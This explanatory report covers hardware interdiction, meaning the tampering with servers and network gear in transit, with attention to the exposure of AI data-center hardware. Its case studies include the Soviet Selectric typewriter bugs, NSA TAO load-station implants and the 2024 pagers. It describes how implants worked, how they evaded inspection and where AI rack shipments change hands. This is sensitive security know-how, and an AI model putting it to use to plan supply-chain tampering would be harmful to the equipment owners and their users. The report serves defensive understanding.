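# Hardware interdiction: tampering with servers and network equipment in transit

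## What is hardware interdiction, and where does it fit in a server's journey?

Hardware interdiction is intercepting equipment on its way from maker to buyer, secretly altering it and sending it on. The buyer receives the machine it ordered from the company it chose, and has no obvious reason to suspect tampering. Microsoft's *Guarding against supply chain attacks* (2020) describes how attackers take the goods to a secure location, unpack and modify them, repack them and return them to their route. They have to work fast because a late delivery may raise suspicion.

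Official definitions differ slightly. NIST's *Threat Category*, an entry in a catalogue by the US standards agency, covers a component intercepted between supplier and acquirer "for the purpose of substitution or manipulation", which includes swapping a device for a doctored copy. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, places the tampering after a system leaves its manufacturer and before the victim puts it to use. Microsoft also includes parts travelling between factories, so the target can be a bare circuit board as well as a finished server. US National Security Agency staff also used the word "interdiction" for modifying equipment in a target's supply chain, in documents that The Intercept published in 2014.

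Nobody outside the agencies knows how often interdiction happens. *Exploding Pagers Sound Global Alarm on Supply-Chain Security* (Martin and Newman, 2024) quotes a former senior US intelligence official who called such operations "rampant", but the official was anonymous and the article gives no cases to support the word. In *ICT Supply Chain Integrity*, Levite (2019) considers it practically impossible to assess the scale of state tampering. Governments keep these operations secret, and a planted weakness can look exactly like a manufacturer's mistake.

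### Four other ways to tamper with equipment

Transit is only one of the points where an adversary can reach a device. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in neurotechnology, also lists design, fabrication, assembly, firmware loading, packaging and storage.

Tampering at the design stage puts the weakness into every unit built from the plans. The same survey gives the example of a widely used contactless access card with a secret access mechanism in its hardware. Anyone who knew of it could get past the card's protections within minutes. An outsider may be able to introduce a weakness through the ready-made circuit blocks that chip designers take from other firms. A government may also ask a company to weaken its own products. The Intercept's documents describe US companies working with the NSA to make their encryption products easier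 to exploit.

Tampering at the factory, which Microsoft calls "seeding", means altering goods on the production line. Attackers may pose as government officials, or bribe or threaten an employee. Microsoft considers this harder than interdiction. *PA-Boot* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on securing the start-up of servers, points out that an attack during manufacturing also cannot easily single out one end product. To reach one particular customer, the attacker must either alter many boards, each of which somebody might examine, or find out in advance which board that customer will get.

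An attacker can also make or sell the goods through a front company. The FBI did this in 2019 with a firm that sold supposedly secure phones to criminals, according to Schneier on Security's *Israel’s Pager Attacks and Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* (2024).

After a server is installed, a technician or an undercover employee can reach it in place, and an attacker may be able to reach it remotely through the maker's update channel. Levite notes that vendors increasingly build in remote access for maintenance, which others could hijack. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) warns that legitimate reprogramming in a repair workshop can hide an unauthorized change. A server that goes back to its maker for repair also travels twice more, so interdiction becomes possible again.

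Interdiction is distinctive because it targets genuine goods that are already addressed. The attacker knows who will receive the machine and needs no help from the company that built it. However, there is little time to work, and someone must open and close a finished product without leaving signs.

### The pager attack of 2024

In September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon, and walkie-talkies followed a day later. The devices belonged to members of Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group, and counts of the dead range from about 30 to 42. The attack is now the most famous case of supply-chain tampering, but it was not an interdiction. *When Everyday Devices Become Weapons* (Sarker, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a "deeply layered false supply chain". Gold Apollo, a real Taiwanese pager company, licensed its design and brand to BAC Consulting, a shell company in Hungary,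 while Norta Global, a shell company in Bulgaria, handled money and distribution. An earlier passage in the same paper conflicts with this account, reporting a belief that Israeli operatives intercepted the pagers during distribution.

The second account is much better supported. In CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, two former agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said that it manufactured the pagers itself and hired the saleswoman Hezbollah was used to dealing with, who did not know whom she was working for. The Algemeiner's *Israel Used Shell Company to Make Hezbollah’s Exploding Pagers* relays a New York Times report, based on unnamed officers, that also rules out tampering with existing devices. All of these sources are anonymous, and the former agents were plainly proud of their work, but the accounts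 agree on this point.

Because Mossad was the seller, it didn't have to intercept a shipment or finish before a delivery date. It began work on the pagers in 2022 and on the walkie-talkies more than a decade before they exploded. It could also choose its customers, and quoted other buyers prices high enough to deter them. Checks for tampering in transit would have been useless because the devices were rigged before they shipped. According to Sarker and colleagues, Hezbollah ran the pagers through airport security scanners and found nothing. The buyer of an intercepted server is in a better position, because an honest manufacturer knows what it built and has other units from the same line for comparison.

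Stratfor's *Israel's Pager Attack Renews Focus on Supply Chains' Physical Security* (2024) judged that few security services could repeat the pager attack, but that many would find new ways to tamper with devices for surveillance. Surveillance is also the more likely aim of tampering with a data center's hardware.

### The parts of a GPU server

An AI server is a computer built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Its motherboard, the main circuit board, links the ordinary processors, memory and other components. A network card connects the server to the rest of the data center, usually through a switch, a separate box that passes traffic between machines. A rack is the cabinet that holds a set of servers with their switches, power supply and cooling.

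Most of these parts have their own small processors, which need firmware. Firmware is low-level software that is stored on a device's own chips and runs before or beneath the operating system. On a motherboard, it usually sits in flash memory, a type of chip that keeps its contents without power and that the maker can rewrite when it issues an update. One of the small processors, the baseboard management controller (BMC), lets administrators control the server remotely, even when the main processors are switched off. An engineer can use the BMC to restart a crashed machine from another continent, and an intruder who controls it gets the same remote access.

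Zhang and colleagues describe secure boot, a server's defense against altered firmware. When the power comes on, the processor runs a short program permanently stored inside the chip. This program checks the digital signature on the next piece of firmware and starts it only if the signature is valid. That piece checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. All of these checks depend on the first one, and the chip or circuit that performs it is called the root of trust. If an attacker controls the root of trust, the later checks can't be relied on. Zhang and colleagues also point out that in a machine with several processors, secure boot verifies the firmware but not the additional processors, so someone who intercepted the server could swap one for a malicious copy. They propose a protocol that would require each processor to prove its identity.

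### Altered firmware and added parts

Someone with physical access to a finished server can change it in two ways. One is to add or replace a component. Microsoft describes implants small enough to attach to a chip, fit between the layers of a circuit board or pass for a legitimate part. Even a well-disguised implant takes up space and has to connect to something, so an inspector with a good picture of the original board has at least a chance of spotting it.

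The other way is to rewrite the firmware, which changes only the data in a memory chip already on the board. No part is added, so a photograph or an X-ray of the board would look the same before and after. To detect the tampering, someone has to read out the chip's contents and compare them with a copy known to be good.

In *Interdiction in Practice*, Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues (2019) tampered with a commercial USB drive that encrypts its contents and holds a US government security certification. They changed only data stored in one of its memory chips. The drive still worked as its owner would expect, but the researchers could recover everything on it. According to the paper, firmware is relatively easy to alter where a device neither blocks access to it nor tests itself, but changing the circuits inside an ordinary chip requires access to the factory that makes it. An interdictor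 can therefore reprogram, replace or add chips, but cannot redesign them.

The two methods can also overlap. Zhang and colleagues mention a proof of concept in which an added part, called an interposer, sits between a flash chip and the BMC and alters the firmware as it passes between them. The data in the flash chip stays correct, so checking the chip alone would not reveal the tampering, but an inspection of the board could find the interposer.

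Both kinds of tampering are hard to remove. Altered firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system or a new hard drive, and Microsoft warns that the whole machine often has to be replaced.

### From the assembly plant to the data center

Hardware interdiction could expose an AI developer's model weights and credentials. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Credentials are the passwords and cryptographic keys that open other systems. A new server holds neither while it travels, but an implant added during the journey, which the developer can only partly monitor, would already be in place when they are loaded, possibly in a data center abroad.

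Many of these journeys start in Taiwan. According to Chatterjee (2026), in *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?*, Taiwan's exports reached $574.3 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and data-processing machines made up 33.5% of that, or roughly $190 billion. John (2026), in *Asia to North America*, calls that route the hottest lane in air cargo and credits AI hardware. The fullest description of how a rack travels is *The Logistics Challenges of the Global AI Infrastructure Buildout*, from Dimerco, a Taiwanese freight forwarder (a company that arranges transport for others). It is sales material that focuses on damage and delay and hardly mentions espionage, but it is still a good guide to who handles the goods.

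A rack bound for a data center in another country might be assembled in Taiwan. The assembler is the first to hold the rack, which it builds from boards, chips and switches that other suppliers shipped separately. A finished rack costs nearly $4 million, so before pickup the freight forwarder arranges an inspection, compares the goods with the order and packing list, and has them photographed. Indicators on the crate show whether it has been tipped or jolted along the way.

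The forwarder then takes charge. The rack may wait in a free trade zone or a bonded warehouse, where goods can stay under customs control before anyone pays duty, while staff gather the rest of the shipment. At Dimerco's warehouse in Singapore, workers have also packed and relabelled controlled components for export. The exporting country may require a permit and a check on the final user. At the airport, cargo handlers secure the rack under netting with others, and the airline carries it from there. The route may be indirect. Dimerco says freight from Taiwan to the United States can go through mainland China when aircraft are scarce.

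Large orders, such as the 320 racks Dimerco recently moved for one project, rarely travel together because insurers limit how much value may go on a single flight or truck. The forwarder may have to spread an order over three flights a week. Dimerco's *Logistics of Building a Global AI Data Center* describes scattering sea containers across several port terminals while they await customs clearance. Splitting an order protects the insurer against one large loss, but it also means that a buyer who wanted to watch the whole order would have to watch several places at once.

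When a rack arrives in the host state, the country where the data center is located, a terminal or warehouse operator holds it, but the customs authority decides when it may leave and can open it for inspection. The developer may have no staff there. TecEx's *White-Glove Delivery of Liquid-Cooled GB200s from the Netherlands to Iceland* describes a multinational AI company that needed racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips in Iceland but had no registered entity there to import them and no suitable direct air freight. It hired TecEx, a shipping firm, to bring them in.

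After customs clearance, a trucking company takes over the shipment. If the building is not ready, another operator stores the rack temporarily near the site. Dimerco estimates that a late shipment that delays a data center's opening by two days costs millions, so a missing rack would draw attention quickly, but a rack stored in a warehouse until its installation date would not.

DHL promises a documented trail of every person who handles a server shipment "within our network", and other carriers keep their own records. A full chain of custody, the record of who held an item, where and when, would have to join those records across every handover, including the time in customs. The last handover takes place at the data center's busy gate. FedEx's *Inside The AI Data Center Supply Chain* reports that an AI data center under construction often receives 500 to 1,000 deliveries a day, with GPU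 racks arriving among the structural steel. The data center's operator has the rack only after a specialist crew unloads it and moves it into position.

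## How did the Soviet Union bug typewriters bound for US diplomats?

Between 1976 and 1984, Soviet intelligence used implants inside electric typewriters to collect text that American diplomats typed in Moscow and Leningrad (now St Petersburg). The NSA found sixteen bugged machines, thirteen at the embassy in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad. Soviet technicians probably installed the implants before the typewriters reached the diplomats, which would make this one of the best-documented cases of hardware interdiction.

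The NSA called its investigation Project GUNMAN. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) gives the fullest account, drawing on internal reports from the 1980s and interviews with participants. Maneki was an NSA historian, so this is the agency's account of its own success, and many of the interviews took place more than twenty years after the events. An internal NSA history from 1998, once top secret, gives a shorter account that agrees on the main story but differs on some details.

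### The warning from an allied embassy

In August 1983 the NSA learned that an American ally had found a Soviet implant in its embassy's equipment, and sent analysts to examine it. The device was wireless and remotely controlled. Someone without technical training could install it quickly, and an ordinary search would probably miss it. The analysts thought that making its components required a large, modern industrial base, so they assumed that the Soviet Union had built more than one. They also reasoned that the KGB, the Soviet security service, would surely put as much effort into bugging the United States as it had into bugging an ally.

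The ally was probably France. Maneki does not name it, and censors blacked out the name in the declassified original of NSA's *Learning from the Enemy*. Dobbs (1985), in *Soviets Spied on Embassy, French Say*, reported that the magazine Le Point had obtained a message sent by the French embassy in Moscow on 11 January 1983. According to the message, bugs had been found in all of the embassy's teleprinters, the machines that sent and printed its telegrams, which had been installed between October 1976 and February 1977. Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug*, a detailed technical reconstruction, also names France, citing a 2015 article on a Russian website.

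The dates are compatible, because the French could have found the bugs in January and told the Americans in August. Maneki also writes that the ally's bug was in a different type of equipment from the American ones, which would fit a teleprinter. However, the French foreign ministry refused to comment on Le Point's report. Dobbs does not explain how the bugs got into the teleprinters, so the French case can't count as a second interdiction.

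### Eleven tons of equipment and one extra coil

The NSA decided to replace all the electronic equipment in the Moscow embassy and examine the old equipment in the United States. President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984. Very few people knew about it, partly because the agency feared the KGB would interfere. Even the ambassador, Arthur Hartman, learned of it only when NSA staff arrived with a handwritten note. Hartman told embassy staff that their communications were getting an upgrade. That spring the agency brought in the replacements under close guard and took away about 11 tons of equipment, including teleprinters, computers, copiers and cipher machines.

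The planners of the swap initially overlooked the embassy's roughly 250 Selectrics, a popular electric typewriter made by IBM, even though some were used for classified text. IBM's factory in Kentucky could supply only 50 replacements. According to the agency's internal history, the official in charge would have shipped the other equipment without them if they had arrived late. The new typewriters went to the most sensitive parts of the embassy, and 44 old ones went back to the United States.

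About 25 people searched the returned equipment. They began with the cipher machines, where many of them expected to find a bug. They inspected each item by eye, X-rayed it and compared the image with a known standard for that type of equipment. Walter Deeley, the head of communications security, offered $5,000 to whoever found something, but for two months nobody did.

On the evening of 23 July 1984, technician Michael Arneson noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a Selectric. He then X-rayed the whole machine and saw unexpected circuits around the keyboard. The next morning the engineers argued about whether this was a bug, since some typewriters had a memory that could account for extra circuits. They decided it probably was one because so many of the circuits were inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine. Arneson later said the discovery was lucky, and that after so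 many X-rays it would have been easy to miss.

The search was slow and expensive. The team had used 10,000 sheets of X-ray film when Polaroid made only about 3,000 a year. One analyst had been discouraging colleagues from using so much, but they could not have seen the bug without X-rays.

The engineers then took apart a bugged typewriter and an ordinary one to compare them. The ordinary machine served as a reference unit, a device known to be unaltered and used for comparison with a suspect one. The comparison gave the engineers a list of differences to look for, and they trained staff from other agencies to check equipment in the field. The checks found seven more bugged typewriters in Moscow and three in Leningrad.

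Maneki counts six bugged machines among the first 44, but the internal history gives ten for the first shipment. Ten is also the number inspectors found later, so the two figures may be mixed up in the internal history. Both accounts give a total of sixteen.

The table shows when the sixteen machines were shipped. The dates come from Maneki, and the number in each Leningrad shipment from Crypto Museum.

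| Shipped | Destination | Bugged typewriters | Power source of the implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | Moscow | 1 | Batteries |
| April 1977 | Moscow | 2 | Batteries |
| April 1977 | Leningrad | 2 | Batteries |
| November 1977 | Moscow | 1 | Mains |
| February 1982 | Moscow | 5 | Mains |
| March 1982 | Leningrad | 1 | Batteries |
| January 1984 | Moscow | 4 | Mains |

The operation lasted nearly eight years, but most of the bugged typewriters were in use for less time. Ten of the sixteen date from 1982 or later. The last four went to Moscow five months after the NSA learned of the bug in the allied embassy and a month before Reagan approved the search.

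### How the implant read a keystroke

Most typewriters of the time had a separate metal arm for each character, but a Selectric had a single ball with all the characters on its surface. When a typist pressed a key, the ball turned and tilted until the right character faced the paper, then struck an inked ribbon.

Twelve of the sixteen bugged typewriters were Selectric IIs, whose ball carried 88 characters in four rows of 22. Half of the ball held the 44 lower-case characters and the other half the 44 upper-case ones, and the Shift key turned it halfway round. The other four typewriters were Selectric IIIs, whose ball had 96 characters, 48 in each case.

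Six metal arms, which Maneki calls bails, controlled the ball's position. Crypto Museum explains that two of them tilted the ball to select one of four rows, and the other four rotated it to one of eleven positions, from five steps in one direction to five in the other. This gave 44 combinations of tilt and rotation. Each key moved a different set of arms, so the typewriter was already turning each keystroke into a six-bit code. To identify the key, the Soviet engineers needed only a way to detect which arms had moved.

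Soviet engineers replaced parts of the typewriter with lookalikes. They swapped the original bails, which were made of magnetizable metal, for non-magnetizable ones with a strong magnet in each tip. They also replaced an aluminum support bar beneath the keyboard with a hollow one that contained the electronics. The new bar looked solid and was difficult to open. According to Crypto Museum, even a trained IBM service engineer could not have distinguished it from the original.

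When the typist pressed a key, some of the six bails moved and carried their magnets with them. Six magnetic sensors inside the bar, lined up with the tips of the bails, detected the movement through the aluminum. The electronics converted the readings into a digital signal and compressed it from six bits to four. The implant's memory could hold eight of these codes. When it was full, a transmitter sent them to a nearby listening post in a radio burst in the 30, 60 or 90 MHz band. At a typing speed of 60 words a minute, the memory would fill about every two seconds.

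KGB operators could turn the implant on and off by remote control. Some versions used part of the typewriter's mechanism as an antenna. The battery-powered versions ran on eight, nine or ten batteries, while others drew mains power, in some cases through a modified power switch. The modified switch caught Arneson's attention. The battery-powered implants did not need one, so an X-ray of the switch alone would have missed them.

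When the news broke in 1985, outsiders guessed at other mechanisms. An expert quoted in Discover magazine thought a hidden listening device might have timed the sounds of the spinning ball. An NSA engineer who had studied the implant told Maneki this was a good idea but wrong. The agency's internal history describes sensors that detected small changes in current as the ball rotated. Maneki's account is more convincing because investigators found the replacement bails, with their magnets, in all sixteen machines.

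### Sixteen codes for 44 characters

The compression made the intercepted text ambiguous. Six bits allow 64 combinations, enough for 44 characters, but four bits allow only 16, so on average nearly three characters shared each code. The implant also could not detect whether the typist was holding down Shift, so all 88 characters on the ball had to fit into the same 16 codes.

The implant could not detect the space bar, Tab, Shift or Backspace, because none of them moved the bails it monitored. Crypto Museum also lists the carriage return. The implant missed the hyphen too, because it was at the ball's resting position and could be typed without turning or tilting the ball. The KGB would therefore have received text without capitals or spaces, in which a typing error and its correction might both appear.

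Some details would have been hard to read even without the compression. In an example from Crypto Museum, "Tulip Hotel (room A-23)" becomes "tuliphotel8rooma239", and a reader could easily take the room number to be A-239. The brackets turn into digits because each shares a position with a digit on the other half of the ball.

Exactly how the implant reduced six bits to four is not known. Maneki mentions a four-bit "frequency select word" but does not explain the term. Crypto Museum makes what it calls an educated guess, based on how often each letter appears in English. The nine most common letters would each have their own code, the other seventeen would share six, and the last code would cover punctuation.

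Under that scheme, most of a message would be clear, since the nine most common letters make up roughly 70% of ordinary English text. The KGB could have worked out many of the remaining letters from context. For example, if B, P and V shared a code, and that code came before the letters I, S and A, the word could be "bisa", "pisa" or "visa". "Bisa" is not an English word, and "visa" would be far more likely than "pisa" in a letter about a traveler's documents.

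Names and numbers would have been harder to recover. An unfamiliar surname may have several equally plausible spellings, and the rest of a sentence may not show whether a meeting is on the 14th or the 17th. Crypto Museum points out that adding digits to its scheme would mean grouping more characters together or giving digits the same codes as letters. Either would make a date or a telephone number difficult to recover.

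Crypto Museum says the implant could also have spread each six-bit reading over more than one four-bit word, which would have preserved all the information, but considers this less likely. Maneki's description of a memory that held eight four-bit characters is also evidence against this possibility.

NSA analysts used probability to work out how the Soviets had likely recovered the text. They wrote an internal report on text recovery from the Selectric III as late as July 1991. Maneki calls the typewriters a lucrative source for the Soviets but says the damage was hard to quantify.

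According to the NSA's internal history, the embassy's second-ranking diplomat, its human rights officer and the consul general in Leningrad all used bugged typewriters. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Suspected Embassy Spying for Years* (1987) reports another in Ambassador Hartman's office. The internal history also lists the agricultural attaché's typewriter as a source of some of the best information, although the declassified text does not explain how the NSA knew this. The KGB had bugged about one in twenty of the embassy's Selectrics, and it may not have been able to choose which offices received them.

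### Why the implants went unnoticed for eight years

A US technician examined typewriters at the Moscow embassy in 1978 and found no bugs. The technician assumed that any bug would involve the power supply, and so X-rayed only the motor, its start capacitor and the switch. Battery-powered implants did not alter any of these parts, and their electronics were in the support bar, which was not X-rayed.

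This explains how the inspection missed the three battery-powered machines that had been shipped to Moscow by then, though it does not fully explain the fourth. Maneki writes that the implants ran on batteries in 1978, but also that the first mains-powered one was shipped in November 1977. That typewriter may have arrived after the inspection, or the technician may not have examined it. Its power parts may also have looked normal, since only some of the mains-powered versions had a modified switch.

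Inspectors found another clue that year, a large antenna in an embassy chimney. According to the NSA's internal history, it had been cut for 60 and 90 MHz, two of the three bands the implants used, but nobody could work out what it was for. Crypto Museum suggests that it relayed early implants' signals, which may have been too weak to reach the listening post directly. CBS Evening News' *Electronic Spy Operation* (1985) reported that intelligence experts had also linked the antenna to an earlier version of the bugging operation.

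The newspaper article *Soviets regularly foil U.S. security efforts* (Gertz, 1987) reported that US officials discovered KGB attempts to bug typewriters in 1978 and "thwarted the effort". If they did stop one attempt, they missed others, because machines shipped in 1976 and 1977 still contained implants in 1984.

Inspectors also searched for suspicious radio signals, but much of their equipment dated from the 1950s. The bursts were too short for their older spectrum analyzers, which show signals by frequency, to register. The KGB had also chosen frequencies in the same band as Soviet television stations, whose broadcasts hid the bursts, and it could switch the implants off during inspections. Newer analyzers with a memory might have picked up the bursts, but only if the typewriter and the implant were both on and the inspector had tuned to the right frequency range.

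Another tool, the nonlinear junction detector, can find electronics that are switched off. It sends out a radio signal and detects the harmonics (multiples of the signal's frequency) that electronic components send back. The implant filtered out these harmonics, which Maneki takes as a sign that the Soviet designers knew which methods American inspectors used.

Poor records made it harder to trace the machines after the discovery. State Department staff usually moved to new posts every two years, and the embassy and consulate routinely destroyed records on the same schedule. The FBI tried but failed to establish when each bugged typewriter had arrived, where it had been and who had used it. This seems to conflict with the shipping dates in Maneki's history and the list of offices in the agency's internal history. The investigators may have had shipping information from elsewhere and seen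 where the typewriters were in 1984, but been unable to reconstruct the years in between.

The State Department also gave typewriters less protection than cipher equipment. Its rules required couriers to carry any equipment that would process classified information, but some typewriters travelled by ordinary freight with office furniture. The Soviet Union, by contrast, banned its staff from using electric typewriters for classified work, sent manual ones to its embassies in diplomatic pouches and kept them in sealed containers when not in use. The State Department did not respond to these signs of danger, and it waited until 1988 to build a facility to inspect and package such equipment before shipping it abroad.

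### Where the implants were installed

Maneki writes that Soviet intelligence "most likely" installed the implants while Soviet customs officials held the typewriters. This is an inference, because neither of the NSA's histories cites a witness, a Soviet document or damaged packaging. A footnote in the declassified original attributes the conclusion to an FBI report of 15 March 1985. Ten days later, CBS Evening News reported that officials did not know exactly how the Russians had installed the bugs.

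The NSA's internal history also says that the bugs were installed in transit, while the machines were awaiting customs inspection, but it gives the place more tentatively, as "perhaps Poland or Moscow itself". Crypto Museum repeats this suggestion but cites the internal history, so it doesn't provide independent support.

The KGB had an opportunity to bug the typewriters that went by ordinary freight, because no Americans guarded them. It could have recognized the most promising ones by their Tempest modifications. Tempest was the US code name for work on the stray signals that electronic equipment gives off, and the modifications were meant to stop eavesdroppers from using these signals to recover information.

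NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install an implant in half an hour, and Crypto Museum puts the whole job, including unpacking and repacking, at less than an hour. At that rate, one person could have altered all five typewriters shipped in February 1982 in an afternoon. A delay of a few hours would be hard to distinguish from ordinary customs processing. Customs officials could therefore have given the KGB enough time, but a technician could also have done the half-hour installation inside the embassy at night.

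The KGB was also known to intercept American shipments. An intelligence official told The Wall Street Journal that the Soviets repeatedly "lost" US diplomatic pouches, usually for several days. Gertz reported that the KGB intercepted a pouch of new communications equipment the day after a 1977 fire at the embassy. Both newspapers also reported that the typewriters had been bugged before delivery, but their sources were anonymous and may simply have been repeating the FBI's conclusion.

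The implants offer some further evidence that the KGB altered each machine once, on its way in. The Moscow typewriters shipped in 1976 and 1977 contained early versions, while those shipped in 1982 and 1984 had more advanced ones. Technicians with free access to the embassy might have upgraded the older machines too. The three machines in Leningrad also fit this explanation, because customs officials handled goods for both cities, while access to the Moscow embassy would not have helped the KGB reach the Leningrad consulate.

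Two other explanations appeared in the press in April 1987, during a scandal over Marine embassy guards' relationships with Soviet women. The Press' *Embassy typewriters wired to transmit* (1987) repeated a U.S. News & World Report claim that guards had let in Soviet agents, who tapped electric typewriters. About two weeks later, U.S. News & World Report's *How to protect U.S. embassies* (1987) described a shipment of typewriters left in an unguarded embassy room, next to the workshop of a Soviet technician known as "Radio Sasha". The magazine assumed the technician had bugged them.

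The two stories may refer to different incidents, but neither explains all sixteen machines well. Maneki found no indication that any American was involved, which counts against the story about the guards. The technician could have altered new machines as they arrived in Moscow, but that would not explain the ones in Leningrad.

The later battery-powered implants had a test point beneath a screw, where someone could insert a probe to check whether the batteries still had power. A technician might have used it before sending the typewriter on, but it would also have been useful to someone who could visit the machine after delivery, and the embassy employed Soviet citizens. Even if the KGB installed every implant in transit, it may have relied on people inside the buildings to maintain some of them.

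## How did the NSA tamper with routers and servers in transit?

By 2010 the NSA was diverting shipments of routers and servers to a secret location, installing implants in them and sending them on to their buyers. A router directs traffic between networks, so a spy who controls one may be able to monitor everyone whose traffic passes through it.

Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013. Outsiders have only the agency's own documents to study, whereas the engineers who studied the Soviet typewriters could take apart sixteen altered machines. NSA staff wrote the documents for colleagues and had little reason to invent operations, but they did have reason to present their unit's work as a success.

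The German magazine Der Spiegel made the practice public in December 2013, reporting that Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking unit, intercepted computer deliveries (cited in Associated Press, 2013). The magazine wrote that the NSA expected to have infiltrated about 85,000 computers by the end of that year, by far the majority of them over the internet (quoted in MacDailyNews, 2013). Interdiction would have accounted for only part of the rest, and the quoted passage gives no figure for it.

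### From interception to the "load station"

The fullest description of the method is *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*, a June 2010 article for SIDtoday, the NSA's internal news site. SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is intelligence gathered by intercepting communications. The author, whose name is blacked out, was chief of the Access and Target Development section. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the article in May 2014 with his book *No Place to Hide*.

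The NSA intercepted network equipment on its way to a target and redirected it to a secret location called a "load station". There, TAO employees opened the packages and installed beacons, with support from the Remote Operations Center, which controlled the agency's implants and collected their data. They then repacked the devices and sent them on to the buyer.

A beacon is an implant that contacts its operator once the device is running, allowing further access. The author does not explain why TAO used beacons instead of installing a complete set of spying tools at the start. One likely reason is that someone who intercepts a device can't be sure where in a network it will end up, or whether the buyer will use it at all. With a beacon, operators could wait until the device was in place before deciding what to do with it.

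The author calls these "some of the most productive operations in TAO" because they placed access points inside well-defended networks in advance. The article does not give the number of shipments, or the share of beacons that failed or that buyers discovered. According to The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a 2007 presentation about TAO also credited covert changes to software and firmware, made over a network or through interdiction, with some of US intelligence's "most significant successes".

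The author also doesn't say who stopped the shipments, how long the work took, or whether the beacons were added parts or altered firmware. The author thanks "Intelligence Community partners", meaning other US intelligence agencies, but doesn't say what they did.

In *How the NSA tampers with US-made internet routers*, Greenwald makes stronger claims than the internal NSA article does. He writes that the NSA "routinely receives – or intercepts" equipment exported from the United States and repackages the devices with a factory seal. The NSA article does not mention American exports or factory seals, or indicate how routine the work was. Greenwald had access to many other documents and may have relied on them for these details.

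### What the two photographs show

The article includes two photographs, which NSA captions describe as intercepted packages being "opened carefully" and a load station implanting a beacon. According to The Desk's *Cisco slams NSA for intercepting packages en route to customers*, the first shows four people removing tape from a box with the branding of Cisco, a large American maker of network equipment. More Cisco boxes are visible around the room, which looks like part of a warehouse.

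The photographs do not show the model, buyer, date or number of devices TAO altered. They also do not link the Cisco boxes to any particular operation, and the article's text does not name a manufacturer.

John Chambers, then Cisco's chief executive, said that if the allegations were true, the photograph "could very likely have been a training exercise", according to Network Computing's *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers To Ask Obama For Changes*. An internal news site might well use a staged picture. That would weaken the photographs as evidence that the NSA tampered with Cisco's products in particular, but it would not undermine the article, which describes a real operation in detail.

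The photographs also don't show whether Cisco knew about the interceptions. The company said it does not work with any government to weaken its products. The Desk pointed out that Mark Chandler, Cisco's general counsel, did not say the company had been completely unaware of the interceptions. Cisco's denial would not rule out, for example, an employee answering an official's question about a delivery.

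However, the NSA may not have needed to ask anyone at Cisco when a router would travel and by what route. A carrier, a freight forwarder or a customs authority could also have told it.

### The Syrian mobile network

The 2010 NSA article gives one example, in which a beacon called back after several months and let the NSA explore a network. The network's name is redacted in the version that Greenwald published, but Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, noted that Der Spiegel had published a more complete copy in January 2015. That copy identifies the buyer as the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, the state-run telephone company.

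The NSA knew before the interception who would receive the equipment and roughly how they would use it. The devices were for Syria's internet backbone, the main links that carry traffic around the country. When the beacon contacted the NSA, TAO used the connection to take further control of the device and survey the network around it.

Analysts then discovered that Syria's GSM mobile phone network used the same backbone. The NSA had never broken into that network before, and the author calls the new access "a real coup".

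TAO could now automatically copy the company's call detail records, which a phone company keeps for billing. These records showed who had called whom and where the subscribers were. From there the NSA reached the records of other mobile networks in the region, including data from GPRS, an early form of mobile internet. It also broke into a GSM switch, a telephone exchange for mobile calls, and could obtain the content of its targets' conversations.

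The Syrian device's position in the network let the NSA spy on people who had never touched it and had no part in buying it, some of them probably in other countries, whereas a bugged typewriter gave the KGB only the text typed on it. The NSA had only partly understood the device's position when it chose the shipment.

The article also does not explain the months of silence. The equipment may have been in storage, or the beacon may have been set to wait. It is unclear how many devices TAO altered. The article refers to "a beacon", while The Intercept describes several, one of which called back. Neither account reports whether any others worked.

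### Which implants came by interdiction

The article does not identify the Syrian implant, but a leaked catalogue, NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008), shows what kinds of tools the NSA had at about that time. Its product sheets, dated between June 2008 and April 2009, describe what each tool did, what it cost and whether it was ready for use. They list interdiction as a way to install or run six of the tools.

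| Product | Target | Form of the implant | Routes listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEITYBOUNCE | Some Dell PowerEdge servers | Altered motherboard firmware | Remote access or interdiction |
| IRONCHEF | An HP ProLiant server | Altered motherboard firmware and an added radio device | Interdiction |
| GINSU | Desktop PCs with an expansion slot | An added part called BULLDOZER, which works with spying software | Interdiction |
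| IRATEMONK | Desktops and laptops with common brands of hard drive | Altered hard-drive firmware | Remote access or interdiction |
| SWAP | Computers with any of several operating systems | Altered motherboard firmware and data in a reserved area of the hard drive | Remote access or interdiction |
| WISTFULTOLL | Windows computers | Software that collects information about the machine | Remote access or interdiction |

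The first five implants were mainly designed to keep other spying software in place. If the owner erased that software, for example by reinstalling the operating system, the implant could restore it. With IRONCHEF, operators who had a listening post within range could also contact the added device by radio, find out why the software had disappeared and install it again.

Interdiction is the only delivery method listed for the two tools with added parts, because those parts had to be physically installed. The other tools changed only data, so operators could deliver them remotely, or by interdiction if the NSA could not reach a machine remotely.

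Installing an implant did not always take much expertise. According to the DEITYBOUNCE sheet, a "non-technical operator" could install that implant from a USB drive. Preparing the implant took more skill, but specialists could do that long before a shipment arrived.

WISTFULTOLL's sheet also describes a non-technical operator with a USB drive, but this operator used the drive to copy information from the computer. A new computer usually contains little worth collecting, so NSA staff may have used "interdiction" more loosely here, to include brief access to a machine that somebody already owned.

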